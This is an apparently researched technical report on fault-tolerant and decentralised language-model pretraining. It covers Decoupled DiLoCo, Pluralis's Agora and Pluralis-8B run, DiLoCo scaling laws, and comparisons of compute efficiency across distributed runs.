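A learner's weight in the average is the number of tokens it has processed multiplied by its tokens per step. Suppose learner A runs 24 steps of one million tokens each. Learner B also runs 24 steps, but half its chips are down, so each step covers half a million tokens. Learner C stalls halfway and runs only 12 steps of one million. Their weights are proportional to 24, 6 and 12. B and C have processed the same amount of text, but C counts for twice as much because its larger batches gave less noisy gradients.

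Missing learners would also make the averaged update larger. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, pseudo-gradients from different learners are almost at right angles to one another, so averaging $M$ of them shrinks their length by a factor of about $\sqrt{M}$. The average would be 0.35 times as long as each pseudo-gradient with eight learners, and 0.5 times as long with four. For most of the model, the synchroniser averages the lengths and directions separately so that the update doesn't grow when learners drop out.

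This weighting relies on counts that the learners report themselves. With eight equal learners, one that claimed to have processed twice as many tokens in the same number of steps would get four times the weight of any other, or 36% of the average instead of 12.5%. That hardly matters inside one company, but an open network that copied the scheme would have to verify the counts or cap the weights.

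### Failure tests on simulated chips

The Google team tested the system with simulated failures. For each training step, a simulator drew the number of failed chips from a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent rare events. A failed chip took its whole slice (a block of connected chips) offline, and the slice came back after a random delay. The simulator recorded these events on an "event tape", along with the learners that contributed to each update. The real system could then replay the tape exactly, using smaller batches to stand in for the missing slices.

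The simulated clusters had up to 2.4 million chips, while the physical system had on the order of a thousand. The goodput figures therefore come from simulation, and only the quality figures come from actual training. The table assumes that each chip fails once a year.

| Learners | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, full restart | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
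| 1, elastic | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 | 94% | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| 4 | 96% | 89% | 82% | 73% |
| 8 | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

An elastic learner can continue with fewer slices after a pause to reorganise. At 1.2 million chips, one elastic learner has a goodput of 58% and eight learners have 88%, so eight would finish the same amount of training in about a third less time. Eight learners on 1.2 million chips have the same goodput as one learner on 150,000, because each of the eight has 150,000 chips and its failures don't pause the other seven.

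The absolute numbers depend heavily on recovery time, which the team set at tens of seconds. Meta's restarts took up to ten minutes on 98,000 GPUs. With a failure every three and a half minutes, as in the 150,000-chip column, a system that took ten minutes to restart would never get any training done. The team assumed a harsh failure rate and fast recovery, so the advantage of having more learners is a safer finding than any single percentage.

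To test quality, the team trained a five-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. Eight learners averaged 69.8 on the text tests, both without failures and with the failure rate of 1.2 million chips, while lock-step training without failures averaged 70.1. The three vision averages ranged from 58.6 to 58.8. Results varied more after a light version of the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. On a test of school mathematics, the lock-step model scored 23.8, the eight-learner model 35.4, and the eight-learner model trained through failures 28.7. On a knowledge test, the lock-step model scored highest, at 21.4, and the eight-learner models scored 18.6 without failures and 18.3 with them. The team reports one figure per setting and no spread. The gap of almost seven points in mathematics between the two eight-learner models, which differ only in their failures, suggests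 a lot of noise. These results make severe damage from failures unlikely, but the tests could miss a loss of a point or two.

The simulated failures are also independent, whereas a power cut or a provider's outage removes many machines at once. The simulated failures affect the training chips, but the design also assumes that the synchroniser's machines are stable.

The same mechanism lets learners join for a while and leave. Starting from four learners, the team added up to 12 more intermittently, keeping the total computation fixed. Doubling the number of learners cut training time by 25%. Lock-step training was no faster with the same extra chips, because the time saved was lost to copying the model to newcomers and exchanging gradients over longer distances.

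### Removing peers in mid-transfer

Agora runs on less reliable machines, because it trains on individually owned GPUs connected by the internet. It splits the model into pipeline stages with several peers at each. Peers at the same stage train independently and, every 20 steps, average 5% of their weights in the background. Twenty rounds, or 400 steps, cover every parameter once.

Pluralis chose this arrangement after trouble with an earlier run, Node-0. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin explains that every Node-0 peer was responsible for averaging a share of the values. If one of three peers dropped out during a round, a third of the values stayed unaveraged, and the survivors' models drifted apart. Some peers averaged with only 10% of the others. In Agora, contributors only send their weights and receive the result, while machines that Pluralis owns do the averaging. This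 makes rounds more robust but dependent on the company.

Avraham and colleagues tested this by shutting down peers during data transfers. When they removed between one and five contributors that were sending their weights, the remaining peers were barely affected, and more than 90% of the data still got through. They also removed four of the machines that do the averaging, once while those machines were receiving weights and once while they were returning results. Those rounds were incomplete, but the following ones were normal.

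The network tests used 16 simulated contributors and four Pluralis machines. Round-trip delay ranged from 0 to 120 milliseconds at 200 megabits per second, with extra runs at 50 and 100 megabits. A round counted as failed if a peer got back less than the full set of averaged values. Fewer than 15% of rounds failed at 200 megabits, and more failed on the slower links. Peers received close to 100% of the values in every setting, so most failed rounds were missing only a tiny share of them.

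The failure rate also fell once the delay passed about 80 milliseconds, but only because training had slowed down and left more bandwidth free for averaging. Pluralis set its admission limits at 200 megabits per second of bandwidth and 80 milliseconds of delay. Much of this testing can run with simple stand-ins for the model's layers, which takes little compute and shows whether messages arrive, but not whether the model learns.

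A peer may also vanish between the forward and backward passes of the same batch. In Agora, a separate program called a trainer keeps the activations, so another peer at that stage can recompute the forward pass and continue. The substitute's weights will have drifted from the original's, so its gradient will be slightly wrong. Avraham and colleagues measured the effect in a model of one billion parameters by choosing the peer for the backward pass afresh each time. By step 8,000 the loss was about 0.4 higher than when the same peer did both passes. Agora therefore sends the backward pass to the original peer and uses a substitute only if that peer has gone.

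### Peers that work at very different speeds

Agora's trainers send more batches to faster peers, so slow peers do not hold up the others, but a slow peer's weights reflect much less data. Avraham and colleagues tested this by slowing the connections of newly joined peers until the busiest peer at a stage processed about two, four or ten times as many batches as the new peers did. They used the one-billion-parameter model, with about 87 arrivals and 87 departures over some 10,000 steps.

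The loss stayed close to that of a run with equal peers and no churn, except for a period after 36 peers with a delay of 80 milliseconds joined. Some averaging rounds then took as long as 277 seconds, and the loss fell more slowly until seven of the 36 had removed themselves and the delays eased.

### Is 85% participation enough?

Agora's last controlled experiment varied averaging failures directly, with all peers working at the same speed. Avraham and colleagues started from a healthy one-billion-parameter run at about step 4,400 and made peers hang or quit abruptly, either while they sent their weights or while results came back. The failures increased from one round in five to every second round, and then to "zombie" peers that failed every round and never left.

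Between steps 9,000 and 12,000, the loss almost stopped falling, at around 3.1, while the participation rate stayed below about 85%. After the faulty peers were gone, at about step 14,000, participation returned to 100% and the loss fell from 3.04 to 2.97. Avraham and colleagues suggest 85% as an empirical operating threshold.

The experiment shows convincingly that widespread averaging failures slow learning and that the harm is reversible, but it is weak evidence for the number. It was a single run of one model, and the failures came in a fixed order, so participation changed together with the type of failure and the stage of training. The run never held participation at 80%, 85% or 90% long enough to compare them. Starting several runs from the same saved model, each at a constant participation rate and with several random seeds, would give a far better estimate.

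The average rate also doesn't show which peers are missing. With 16 peers at a stage, 85% participation could mean that each peer misses about one round in seven. A given parameter would then usually go 400 steps between averages, and occasionally 800 or more. It could also mean that two or three peers never take part, and their weights drift further from the rest for as long as they stay. The second case is probably much worse, and the zombie phase resembled it.

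Other systems tolerate lower participation. In torchft's harsher test, only 63% of groups took part in an average step, and the model still learned. A returning torchft group copies the current weights before it rejoins, so it cannot pull the others towards an old version of the model. An Agora peer that misses a round keeps training from weights that have drifted. The 85% figure, if it holds up, is specific to Agora's way of averaging, and it might change if peers averaged more than 5% of their weights or averaged more often than every 20 steps.

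### Bringing back a peer with old weights

A peer that returns after an absence holds an outdated model, and averaging it in would undo some of the other peers' progress. If eight peers have reached 1.00 for some parameter and a ninth returns with 0.60, an equally weighted average of all nine is 0.96.

Meta's solution lets a returning replica catch up within a single training step. For example, while the healthy replicas train step 100, the returning replica copies the model as it stood after step 99, then contributes a gradient of zero. Every replica applies the same combined gradient to the same weights, so they all start step 101 together. The copying has to finish within one step, about 20 seconds, which is feasible in a data centre but not over home internet.

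Decoupled DiLoCo allows more time to recover. After a short stall, a learner carries on, and the normal cycle of 24 fragments refreshes its weights. After a long stall, it waits for the next fragment from the synchroniser, records that fragment's time stamp, and requests a full copy of the model and the optimiser's state from a healthy learner. The healthy learner sends the copy only after it has received the same fragment. Meanwhile, the returning learner stores all later fragments and applies them once the copy arrives, so it misses no updates. The transfer may take up to 24 synchronisation steps, which limits how stale the copy can be.

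Agora's contributors download a saved model that may be hundreds of steps old. Any contributor that is more than three steps behind goes through two phases.

- For 400 steps it receives averaged weights but has a weight of zero in the average and processes no batches. In the example above, the others would stay at 1.00 and the newcomer would move to 1.00. By the end of the phase, the averaging has covered every parameter once.
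- For another 100 steps it processes real batches, still with zero weight, so that its optimiser can build up a fresh record of recent gradients. The optimiser's running average of squared gradients keeps 95% of its old value at each step, so after 100 steps only $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, of the stale record remains.

This worked in Agora's public run without visible jumps in the loss. At about 50 seconds per step, though, 500 steps take roughly seven hours, during which the newcomer adds nothing to the model. Node-0 let peers join faster, with weights up to five rounds old, and relied on periodic averaging to correct them.

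### When to remove a peer

In lock-step training, the cost of an unreliable machine is easy to estimate. One of $n$ equal machines contributes $1/n$ of the work. If it fails once every $T$ minutes and each failure stops everyone for $R$ minutes, it wastes $R/T$ of everyone's time. Removing it is worthwhile when

$$\frac{R}{T} > \frac{1}{n}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad T < nR.$$

For 12,500 servers and ten-minute restarts, $nR$ is 125,000 minutes, or 87 days. A server that fails more than once every 87 days on average therefore slows training down. Cutting the pause to three minutes lowers the threshold to 26 days. Meta's records show why such machines are worth finding. On the 32,000-GPU job, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and finding the cause took from hours to days. When one learner's failure doesn't stop the others, as in Decoupled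 DiLoCo, even a very unreliable learner is worth keeping as far as speed is concerned.

A system may also remove a peer because its weights have drifted. An Agora peer shuts itself down if it fails two of any three consecutive averaging rounds. The rule also applies during the 500 steps in which a newcomer has zero weight. A peer that fails rounds at random would last about 5,000 rounds on average if it fails 1% of them, about 225 at 5%, and only about 31 at 15%. Those 31 rounds are some 600 steps, barely longer than it takes to rejoin, so a peer with a 15% failure rate would spend more than half its time warming up. More often than not, it would shut down before contributing anything.

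The network tests found failure rates of up to about 15% at Agora's minimum bandwidth, so if the removal rule counts every small gap as a failed round, it would expel many peers whose rounds were 99% complete. A rule based on the share of values received would keep them and still catch the zombies.

Training systems can also give unproven peers less work. The SWARM framework put new peers at the front of the queue so that trainers could quickly learn their speed. Snewin found that in Node-0, slow peers that kept joining and leaving left fast peers short of work and slowed the whole run. Putting newcomers at the back of the queue fixed the problem.

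Agora's removal rule runs on the contributor's own machine, so it works only if the contributor runs the official software. If three of the 16 peers at a stage deliberately failed every round, they would hold participation at 81% without sending any bad values. Agora checks that new peers run unmodified software and can refuse to renew the short-lived credentials that peers need to connect. Avraham and colleagues tested zombies that the experimenters had told to stay in the run, but not peers trying to avoid notice.

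## What changes as the number of peers grows?

Adding peers lets a training run process more text per hour, but the model usually learns slightly less from each unit of computing. This drop in efficiency is modest with eight peers. The main controlled tests use at most 16 peers, so claims about thousands of peers are extrapolations.

### Four kinds of scale

A "large" run can mean many peers, a lot of computing, a big model or long distances between peers, and each of these can grow without the others. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes in a reinforcement-learning run called INTELLECT-2. Those nodes mostly generated answers for a 32-billion-parameter model to learn from. They didn't have to average models with one another, so the run is weak evidence of how well 800 peers could train a model from scratch.

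Total compute can be large even when each participant has little. The volunteer protein-simulation project folding@home peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Epoch AI calculates that 100 days at that rate would total about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The largest decentralised pretraining runs up to the end of 2025 used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations.

If peers each hold a full copy of the model, a bigger model means they have more to send in every averaging round. If they instead split the model into a pipeline, doubling the width of its layers doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computing, so communication takes up a smaller part of the total.

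Distance mainly adds delay and reduces bandwidth. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained by eight learners in four regions of the United States. Each step took about as long as it did with eight learners in one data centre, while lock-step training over the same distances was more than ten times slower. A company planning a lock-step run would reserve extra bandwidth between the sites. The team had not, and it calls the comparison somewhat contrived.

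### Why extra peers teach the model less

Suppose that in one averaging round each peer moves the model 1 unit in a useful direction and 3 units in a random direction that depends on the text it processed. Averaging the updates from eight peers shrinks the random part to 3/√8, or about 1.1, but leaves the useful movement at 1.

A single peer with the same total computing could take eight rounds in a row, moving 8 units in the useful direction with about 8.5 units of noise. The eight peers could match this by multiplying their averaged step by eight if the useful direction stayed the same throughout. In practice it changes as the model learns, and the eight peers all measured it from the same starting point, so larger outer steps recover only some of the lost progress.

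Peers drifted apart during Agora's public run, in which 330 contributor machines and a smaller set owned by Pluralis trained the 8.6-billion-parameter model Pluralis-8B between May and June 2026. Avraham and colleagues compared copies of the same parameters on different Pluralis machines. The variance between copies rose linearly with the time since their last averaging, as it would if each copy drifted at random. The copies also differed slightly more than their average moved between snapshots, which suggests that averaging every 10 steps instead of 20 might have helped. Contributors' copies probably drifted further, because they missed more averaging rounds.

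This drift limited how many machines the run could use. The last pipeline stage had 16 machines and slowed the rest of the pipeline. Pluralis could have added more, but judged, without testing it, that slower learning would outweigh the extra throughput.

### The DiLoCo scaling laws

The most systematic measurements come from Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, on web text, using one, two, four or eight peers that averaged their updates every 30 steps. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, regardless of the number of peers, so adding peers split the same amount of computing into smaller pieces. They tuned the batch size and learning rates for each combination of model size and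 number of peers, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the differences.

The table shows the loss on unseen text for four of the seven sizes.

| Parameters | Ordinary training | 1 peer | 2 peers | 4 peers | 8 peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | 2.451 | 2.464 | 2.472 | 2.493 |
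| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |

A DiLoCo run with one peer does no averaging, but it still applies the outer optimiser every 30 steps, and this alone gave a lower loss than ordinary training at every model size. Adding peers raised the loss, but by less in larger models. With eight peers, the final loss was 3.9% higher than with ordinary training at 35 million parameters and 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion.

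The team then used its fitted formulas to choose settings for models of 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, with at most four peers. Two peers slightly beat ordinary training at both sizes. Four peers did slightly worse than ordinary training, and the gap had stopped shrinking as models grew. It was 0.26% at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion. Better tuning might have narrowed the gap for the two largest models, since their settings were predicted, but these results don't support the hope that the penalty vanishes in very large models.

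DiLoCo's loss also rose slowly once the batch grew past its best size, while ordinary training's rose quickly. Larger batches need fewer sequential steps, so a network with enough machines can finish sooner. Charles and colleagues also tried averaging at intervals from one to 300 steps. Averaging at every step did worst, but among the other intervals, longer ones raised the loss, though by less in larger models. A volunteer run that averages every few hundred steps is therefore likely to have a somewhat larger penalty than the table shows.

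### From eight peers to 10,000

A loss 1% or 2% higher sounds trivial, but loss falls so slowly with computing that closing the gap is expensive. Charles and colleagues fitted one formula to all their DiLoCo runs:

$$L \approx 19.2\,N^{-0.0985}\,M^{0.0116},$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $M$ the number of peers. The amount of text grows in proportion to $N$, and so does the computing needed for each token, so total computing $C$ grows as $N^2$. To keep the loss fixed as $M$ rises, a developer has to train a larger model on more text, and the computing must grow as

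$$C \propto M^{\,2 \times 0.0116/0.0985} \approx M^{0.24}.$$

For eight peers this gives $8^{0.24}$, or about 1.6 times the computing of a single peer.

Epoch AI puts the cost of going from one peer to eight at a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, the penalty is

$$1.5^{\log_8 M} = M^{0.195}, \qquad 10{,}000^{0.195} \approx 6.$$

A network of 10,000 peers would then need about six times as much computing as centralised training to reach the same loss. Epoch AI calls this a naive estimate. It extrapolates about ten doublings in the number of peers from measurements that cover three. The estimate is also sensitive to the starting point. The next table shows the results of the same calculation using individual rows of the loss table and using the formula fitted to all sizes.

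| Starting point | Extra computing, 8 peers | Extra computing, 10,000 peers |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million parameters | 2.2× | 34× |
| 550 million parameters | 1.5× | 6× |
| All sizes together | 1.6× | 9× |
| 2.4 billion parameters | 1.3× | 3.7× |

The bottom row is the most relevant to large models, and it is more encouraging than the headline figure. The baseline for these figures is a single DiLoCo peer, which did slightly better than ordinary training. Compared with ordinary training, eight peers at 2.4 billion parameters need only about 1.2 times the computing.

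Other considerations make the estimate look too low. In the same study, the best batch for the whole network grew roughly as $M^{0.34}$, so each peer's share shrank as $M^{-0.66}$. Going from eight peers to 10,000 would cut that share about 110-fold, so a peer that had processed 100 passages of text per step would process less than one. A real network of 10,000 peers would have to use far larger batches than the best ones, and the experiments don't show how much less efficient that would make training. The formula also leaves out missed rounds and the effects of compressing updates.

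A sixfold penalty would be tolerable for a network that could recruit enough machines, since 10,000 peers would still do as much useful work as about 1,700 perfectly efficient ones. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used by training runs over the internet has grown 20-fold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, a sixfold penalty would set these runs back by about seven months.

An organiser can also avoid having 10,000 separate copies of the model by arranging peers in a pipeline, where only peers at the same stage average with one another. With 10,000 peers spread over 100 stages, there would be 100 copies of each parameter. Epoch AI's rule would then give a penalty of about 2.5, although the rule is based on peers that hold whole models and might not apply to pipelines. Another option is to make each peer larger, as *Covenant-72B* did by requiring several graphics cards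 from each one.

### Sixteen learners and borrowed chips

Newer tests from Google use up to 16 peers, twice the largest number in the scaling-law study. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports training a two-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens with two to 16 learners, both without failures and with simulated failures like those in very large clusters. The scores are averages over the text and vision tests.

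| Learners | Text, no failures | Text, 1.2 million chips | Text, 2.4 million chips | Vision, no failures | Vision, 1.2 million chips | Vision, 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.1 | 54.4 | 54.4 | 36.8 | 35.8 | 37.2 |
| 4 | 55.9 | 55.0 | 54.5 | 36.8 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| 8 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 54.6 | 37.6 | 36.6 | 37.3 |
| 16 | 54.5 | 53.9 | 53.4 | 33.6 | 35.1 | 34.3 |

The scores show no clear trend from two to eight learners. With 16, the vision score is the lowest in every column and the text score is the lowest in two of three. The differences are small and each figure comes from one setting, but a consistent drop across the columns is less likely to be noise than a single gap. More learners raise goodput when chips fail, so 16 might still be the better choice for an unreliable cluster.

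Averaging the lengths and directions of pseudo-gradients separately, instead of taking a plain average, helped more with 16 learners than with eight. With eight learners, it raised the text score from 54.1 to 54.4 and the vision score from 34.2 to 37.6. With 16, it raised them from 52.7 to 54.5 and from 28.2 to 33.6. A method that looks adequate with eight learners can therefore fall short with 16, which is a reason to distrust smooth extrapolations to thousands of learners.

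The team suggests that larger models and longer training would reduce the loss of quality at 16 learners. This is plausible, because eight learners scored slightly below lock-step training after 26 billion tokens (54.4 against 55.1 on text) and slightly above it after 1.3 trillion (64.9 against 64.5). But the longer runs used eight learners, not 16.

A perfect speed-up gives a baseline for the team's test with temporary learners, which imitated chips that become free at night. The extra chips were available for half of the total computing, so with a perfect speed-up, adding a fraction $s$ more chips would reduce the training time to $0.5 + 0.5/(1+s)$ of the original.

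| Extra chips | Perfect speed-up | Decoupled DiLoCo | Lock-step training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 300% | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

Decoupled DiLoCo matched the ideal almost exactly, while lock-step training gained only when the number of chips quadrupled. Model quality barely changed. The largest case, which went from four learners to 16 and back, scored 60.7 on text and 46.1 on vision, against 60.6 and 46.2 with no extra chips. The model was the same size as in the learner-count test but was trained on five times as much text.

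### What it costs to coordinate more peers

Some coordination work hardly grows with the network. A gossip peer needs only a slightly larger random sample of neighbours in a larger network, and the size of a verifier committee depends on the share of dishonest verifiers and the number of votes. Finding other peers and exchanging data with them can take much more work.

Agora's peers find one another and post their progress through a distributed hash table, a directory split among the peers instead of held on a central server. The directory handles around 100,000 operations a minute. When outside contributors joined, the number of peers doubled, but Avraham and colleagues measured about 20% fewer reads per minute and about 60% fewer writes. Each operation took nine or ten times as long as before, and the slowest took seconds, though this settled down later in the run. A slow home machine may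 hold the entry that a fast machine needs, or lie on the route to it, so adding slow peers can reduce the capacity of the whole directory.

Peers also took longer to find one another before each averaging round. They have up to 40 seconds to do so, and the average wait stayed below 20 seconds. The wait grew more when contributors joined than when Pluralis doubled the last stage from eight to 16 of its own machines, so slow and irregular connections seem to matter more than the number of peers, at least at this size.

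Exchanging the data then took up to eight times as long in the stages with contributors. Each contributor had to send about 1,450 megabits per round, which takes about seven seconds at the minimum allowed speed of 200 megabits per second. But some rounds reached the 150-second limit, which slow uploads alone do not explain. Avraham and colleagues suspect broken connections, departures and irregular delays.

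Bandwidth would eventually limit the number of peers at a stage. Four Pluralis machines do the averaging at each stage that accepts contributors, and each machine receives a quarter of every peer's data, or about 360 megabits per peer. Receiving this from 16 peers takes roughly five seconds over a machine's link of about 1,200 megabits per second. With 500 peers at one stage, the transfer would take the full 150 seconds even if the link carried nothing else. Pluralis would have to add more of its own machines as the network grew, or go back to letting contributors do some of the averaging.

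Pluralis also limited the run to about 60 contributors at a time, and let them in gradually because each arrival forces the directory to reorganise itself. Machines at 612 internet addresses asked to join, and 208 got in at least once. The size of the run reflects what its operators thought the system could handle, and the run doesn't show what would have happened with ten times as many contributors.

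### What a large peer count proves

The number of peers in the Agora run depends on what is counted. The run had 330 contributor machines over 40 days, with about 60 contributors at any moment and roughly 100 machines training when Pluralis's own are included. But each parameter had only eight to 16 copies, depending on the stage. The number of copies is the figure comparable to the peer count in DiLoCo experiments, because only machines with copies of the same parameters average with one another and can drift apart.

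The gap is wider in *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,000 nodes rented from three cloud providers in nine regions. Of these, 800 had no graphics card and did only light work, such as voting and passing on messages. The other 200 formed the training pool, from which the system picked 100 in each round. The nodes trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. Each training node held 225 pictures. Over 100 rounds, the whole network processed about 11 million pictures, counting repeats, a tiny workload next to the 500 billion tokens of Pluralis-8B.

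The experiment did measure coordination at that size. The system keeps a reputation score for each node, based on whether its past updates improved the model, and uses the scores to choose trainers, weight their updates and count their votes. A training round took 31.7 seconds with the nodes spread across clouds, compared with 18.4 seconds inside a single cloud. A vote to accept a new model took 4.2 seconds. The number of hops needed to find a node grew with the logarithm of the network's size, as the design predicts, so doubling the network adds at most about one hop.

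These results don't show that 1,000 peers could train a language model. Each peer's ResNet-18 update is about 45 megabytes per round, while a full copy of an 8.6-billion-parameter model is about 34 gigabytes at the same precision, more than 700 times as large. Jia and colleagues also ran most of their tests only once and used rented servers, which probably have better connections than volunteers' home computers.

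| Test | Headline number of peers | Copies that average together | Largest model at that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | 8 | 8 | 2.4 billion parameters |
| *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, learner-count test | 16 | 16 | 2 billion |
| Avraham and colleagues | 330 contributors | 8 to 16 per stage | 8.6 billion |
| Jia and colleagues | 1,000 | 100 per round | About 11 million |

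The test with the most nodes trained by far the smallest model. A useful report would therefore give the number of machines admitted, the number training at once and the number of copies of each parameter, along with the model's size and the total compute. A reader given only the number of machines admitted could mistake a test of messaging and voting for evidence about training large models.

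## How should runs spread across distant sites be compared?

The best-known runs across distant sites used different models, training text, chips, network links and admission rules, so a better result in one of them rarely has a single cause. The first step in comparing them is to put their sizes on a common scale.

Total computing is a better scale than parameters or tokens alone. Passing one token forward through a language model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many. Training therefore needs roughly

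$$C \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}.$$

For INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10²² operations, the same as Epoch AI's figure. For Pluralis-8B it gives 2.6 × 10²², while Avraham and colleagues measured 3.1 × 10²². Compression may explain part of the gap, because the 8.6 billion parameters that Pluralis trained represent a network of about 12 billion. The formula can rank runs that differ several-fold in size, but it can't rank runs that are closer in size.

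| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B | Decoupled DiLoCo across four regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion | 12 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.5 trillion | — |
| Estimated operations | 6 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ | 2.6 × 10²² | — |
| Peers at once | Up to 14 | — | 16.9 contributing, on average | About 60 contributors and 44 Pluralis machines | 8 |
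| Admission | Whitelist | Whitelist | Open to peers with at least eight B200 GPUs | Open, with hardware limits and a cap of 60 | Google only |
| Links | Internet | Internet | Internet, assumed 500 Mb/s down and 110 up | Internet, at least 200 Mb/s | 2–5 Gb/s between regions |
| Operator-owned share | — | — | — | About half the computing power | All |
| Faults | Peers joining and leaving | — | Peers joining and leaving, unused updates | 669 joins, 607 departures, incomplete averaging | — |
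| Reference run | — | — | None at this size | Same model on a dedicated cluster, for 27,000 of 60,000 steps | Eight learners in one data centre, and lock-step training across regions |

Most of the figures for INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's Consilience come from *Covenant-72B* and Epoch AI, which don't report every figure, so several cells are empty. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) gives no token count for the Google run, so the run's total compute is unknown.

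By this estimate, Covenant-72B used about 18 times as much computing as Pluralis-8B for a model with about eight times as many parameters. The row for peers doesn't show how many GPUs each peer had. INTELLECT-1's 14 peers had 112 GPUs in total, and Covenant-72B's 17 had at least 135. Pluralis-8B had about 104 machines with one GPU each, so it had the most peers but the fewest GPUs.

### Forty days of Pluralis-8B

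Pluralis trained its model from 14 May to 23 June 2026 on educational web text. It split the model into seven pipeline stages and used only its own machines for the first 5,000 steps. After that, outsiders could apply to join the five middle stages. Each machine had to meet the limits on bandwidth and delay and have an approved graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory.

The 330 contributor machines, about 60 of them present at a time, joined 669 times and left 607 times, counting each return as a new join. That implies an average stay of about three days, roughly a tenth of which went to a newcomer's seven-hour warm-up. Avraham and colleagues thank 176 operators for supplying the machines.

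The demand figures are easy to misread because many applicants sent thousands of requests each. The system rejected 99.98% of the 3.3 million requests to join, mostly because the run was full, but about a third of the applicants got in.

### What 63% efficiency means

Pluralis measured efficiency in tokens per TFLOP, where a TFLOP is a trillion arithmetic operations. In its steady phase, the run processed about 170,000 tokens a second on GPUs with a combined rated speed of 39,749 TFLOP per second. That is 4.3 tokens per TFLOP, close to the 4.2 that Avraham and colleagues report. They put this at 63% of the efficiency of a conventional cluster of H100 chips training Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size.

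The calculation uses the chips' rated speed, so time spent waiting counts against the run. The next table shows where the waiting happened, measured over steps 20,000 to 30,000.

| Stage | Who supplied the machines | Share of rated computing power | Time GPUs were busy | Share of rated speed achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Pluralis | 10% | 87% | 39% |
| Five middle stages | Contributors and Pluralis | 70% | 42–50% | 19–22% |
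| Last | Pluralis | 20% | 81% | 36% |

The middle stages had most of the hardware but used it about half as efficiently as the other stages. Fast cards on slow connections spent 1.5 to 1.9 times as long waiting for data as computing. Some of this idleness was deliberate, because Pluralis gave these stages spare capacity so that machines leaving would not slow the run. That reserve lowers tokens per TFLOP, so a run without it would score higher until machines started leaving.

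Tokens per TFLOP also depends on the size of the model, because a larger model needs more operations for each token. Covenant-72B's published settings imply about 157,000 tokens per second, nearly as many as Pluralis-8B, although each token took over eight times as many operations. Multiplying tokens per TFLOP by the operations per token corrects for this. Pluralis-8B processed 4.2 tokens per TFLOP and needed about 0.052 TFLOP for each, so it used 4.2 × 0.052, or 22%, of its GPUs' rated speed. The same calculation gives 32% for the H100 cluster, which makes Pluralis-8B's relative efficiency 68% instead of 63%. The correction is small here because the two models are about the same size, but a comparison with a 70-billion-parameter run would be misleading without it.

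The steady rate also overstates the average speed of the whole run. Dividing 500 billion tokens by 40 days gives about 145,000 tokens a second, 15% below the steady rate. The run started more slowly, and throughput later dropped twice, once when a middle stage lost a lot of computing power and once when too few trainers were sending batches into the pipeline.

### A reference run that stopped too early

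For its reference run, Pluralis trained the same model on a dedicated cluster of reliable machines, with the same data, compression and kind of averaging. The public run's loss stayed slightly above the reference's. Both runs used compression, so the gap reflects the effects of churn, unequal machines and incomplete averaging, but not of compression.

The reference run ended after 27,000 steps, 45% of the length of the public run, and the worst disturbances came later. Near step 40,000, many contributors left at once. The loss was unsettled, then recovered within a few thousand steps. Averaging also got worse around step 50,000. Without a reference for those steps, it's impossible to tell whether the model caught up completely or stayed a little behind.

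The final training loss, 2.41, is also hard to compare with other models' losses. Pluralis planned its learning rate (the size of each training step) for 154,900 steps but stopped training at 60,000, when the rate was still over 60% of its peak. Models usually improve noticeably as the learning rate falls towards the end of training, and Pluralis-8B missed most of that improvement.

A small gap in loss can make a large difference to overall efficiency. If the public run's final loss were 0.02 (0.8%) higher than that of a complete reference run, the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to smaller models implies that closing the gap would take about 18% more computing. Overall efficiency would then be 0.63/1.18, or about 53%. The gap is hypothetical and the formula comes from a different training method, but the example shows why hardware efficiency should be reported together with loss.

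### How much of the run belonged to Pluralis?

Pluralis ran the first and last stages, did all the averaging and decided who could join. It also kept four machines in each middle stage and stored the saved models that newcomers downloaded. The first and last stages supplied 30% of the rated computing power. If the company's machines in the middle stages were typical of the 15 or so in each, Pluralis supplied about half the total. Avraham and colleagues write that the run "was not decentralized" and needed specific Pluralis machines.

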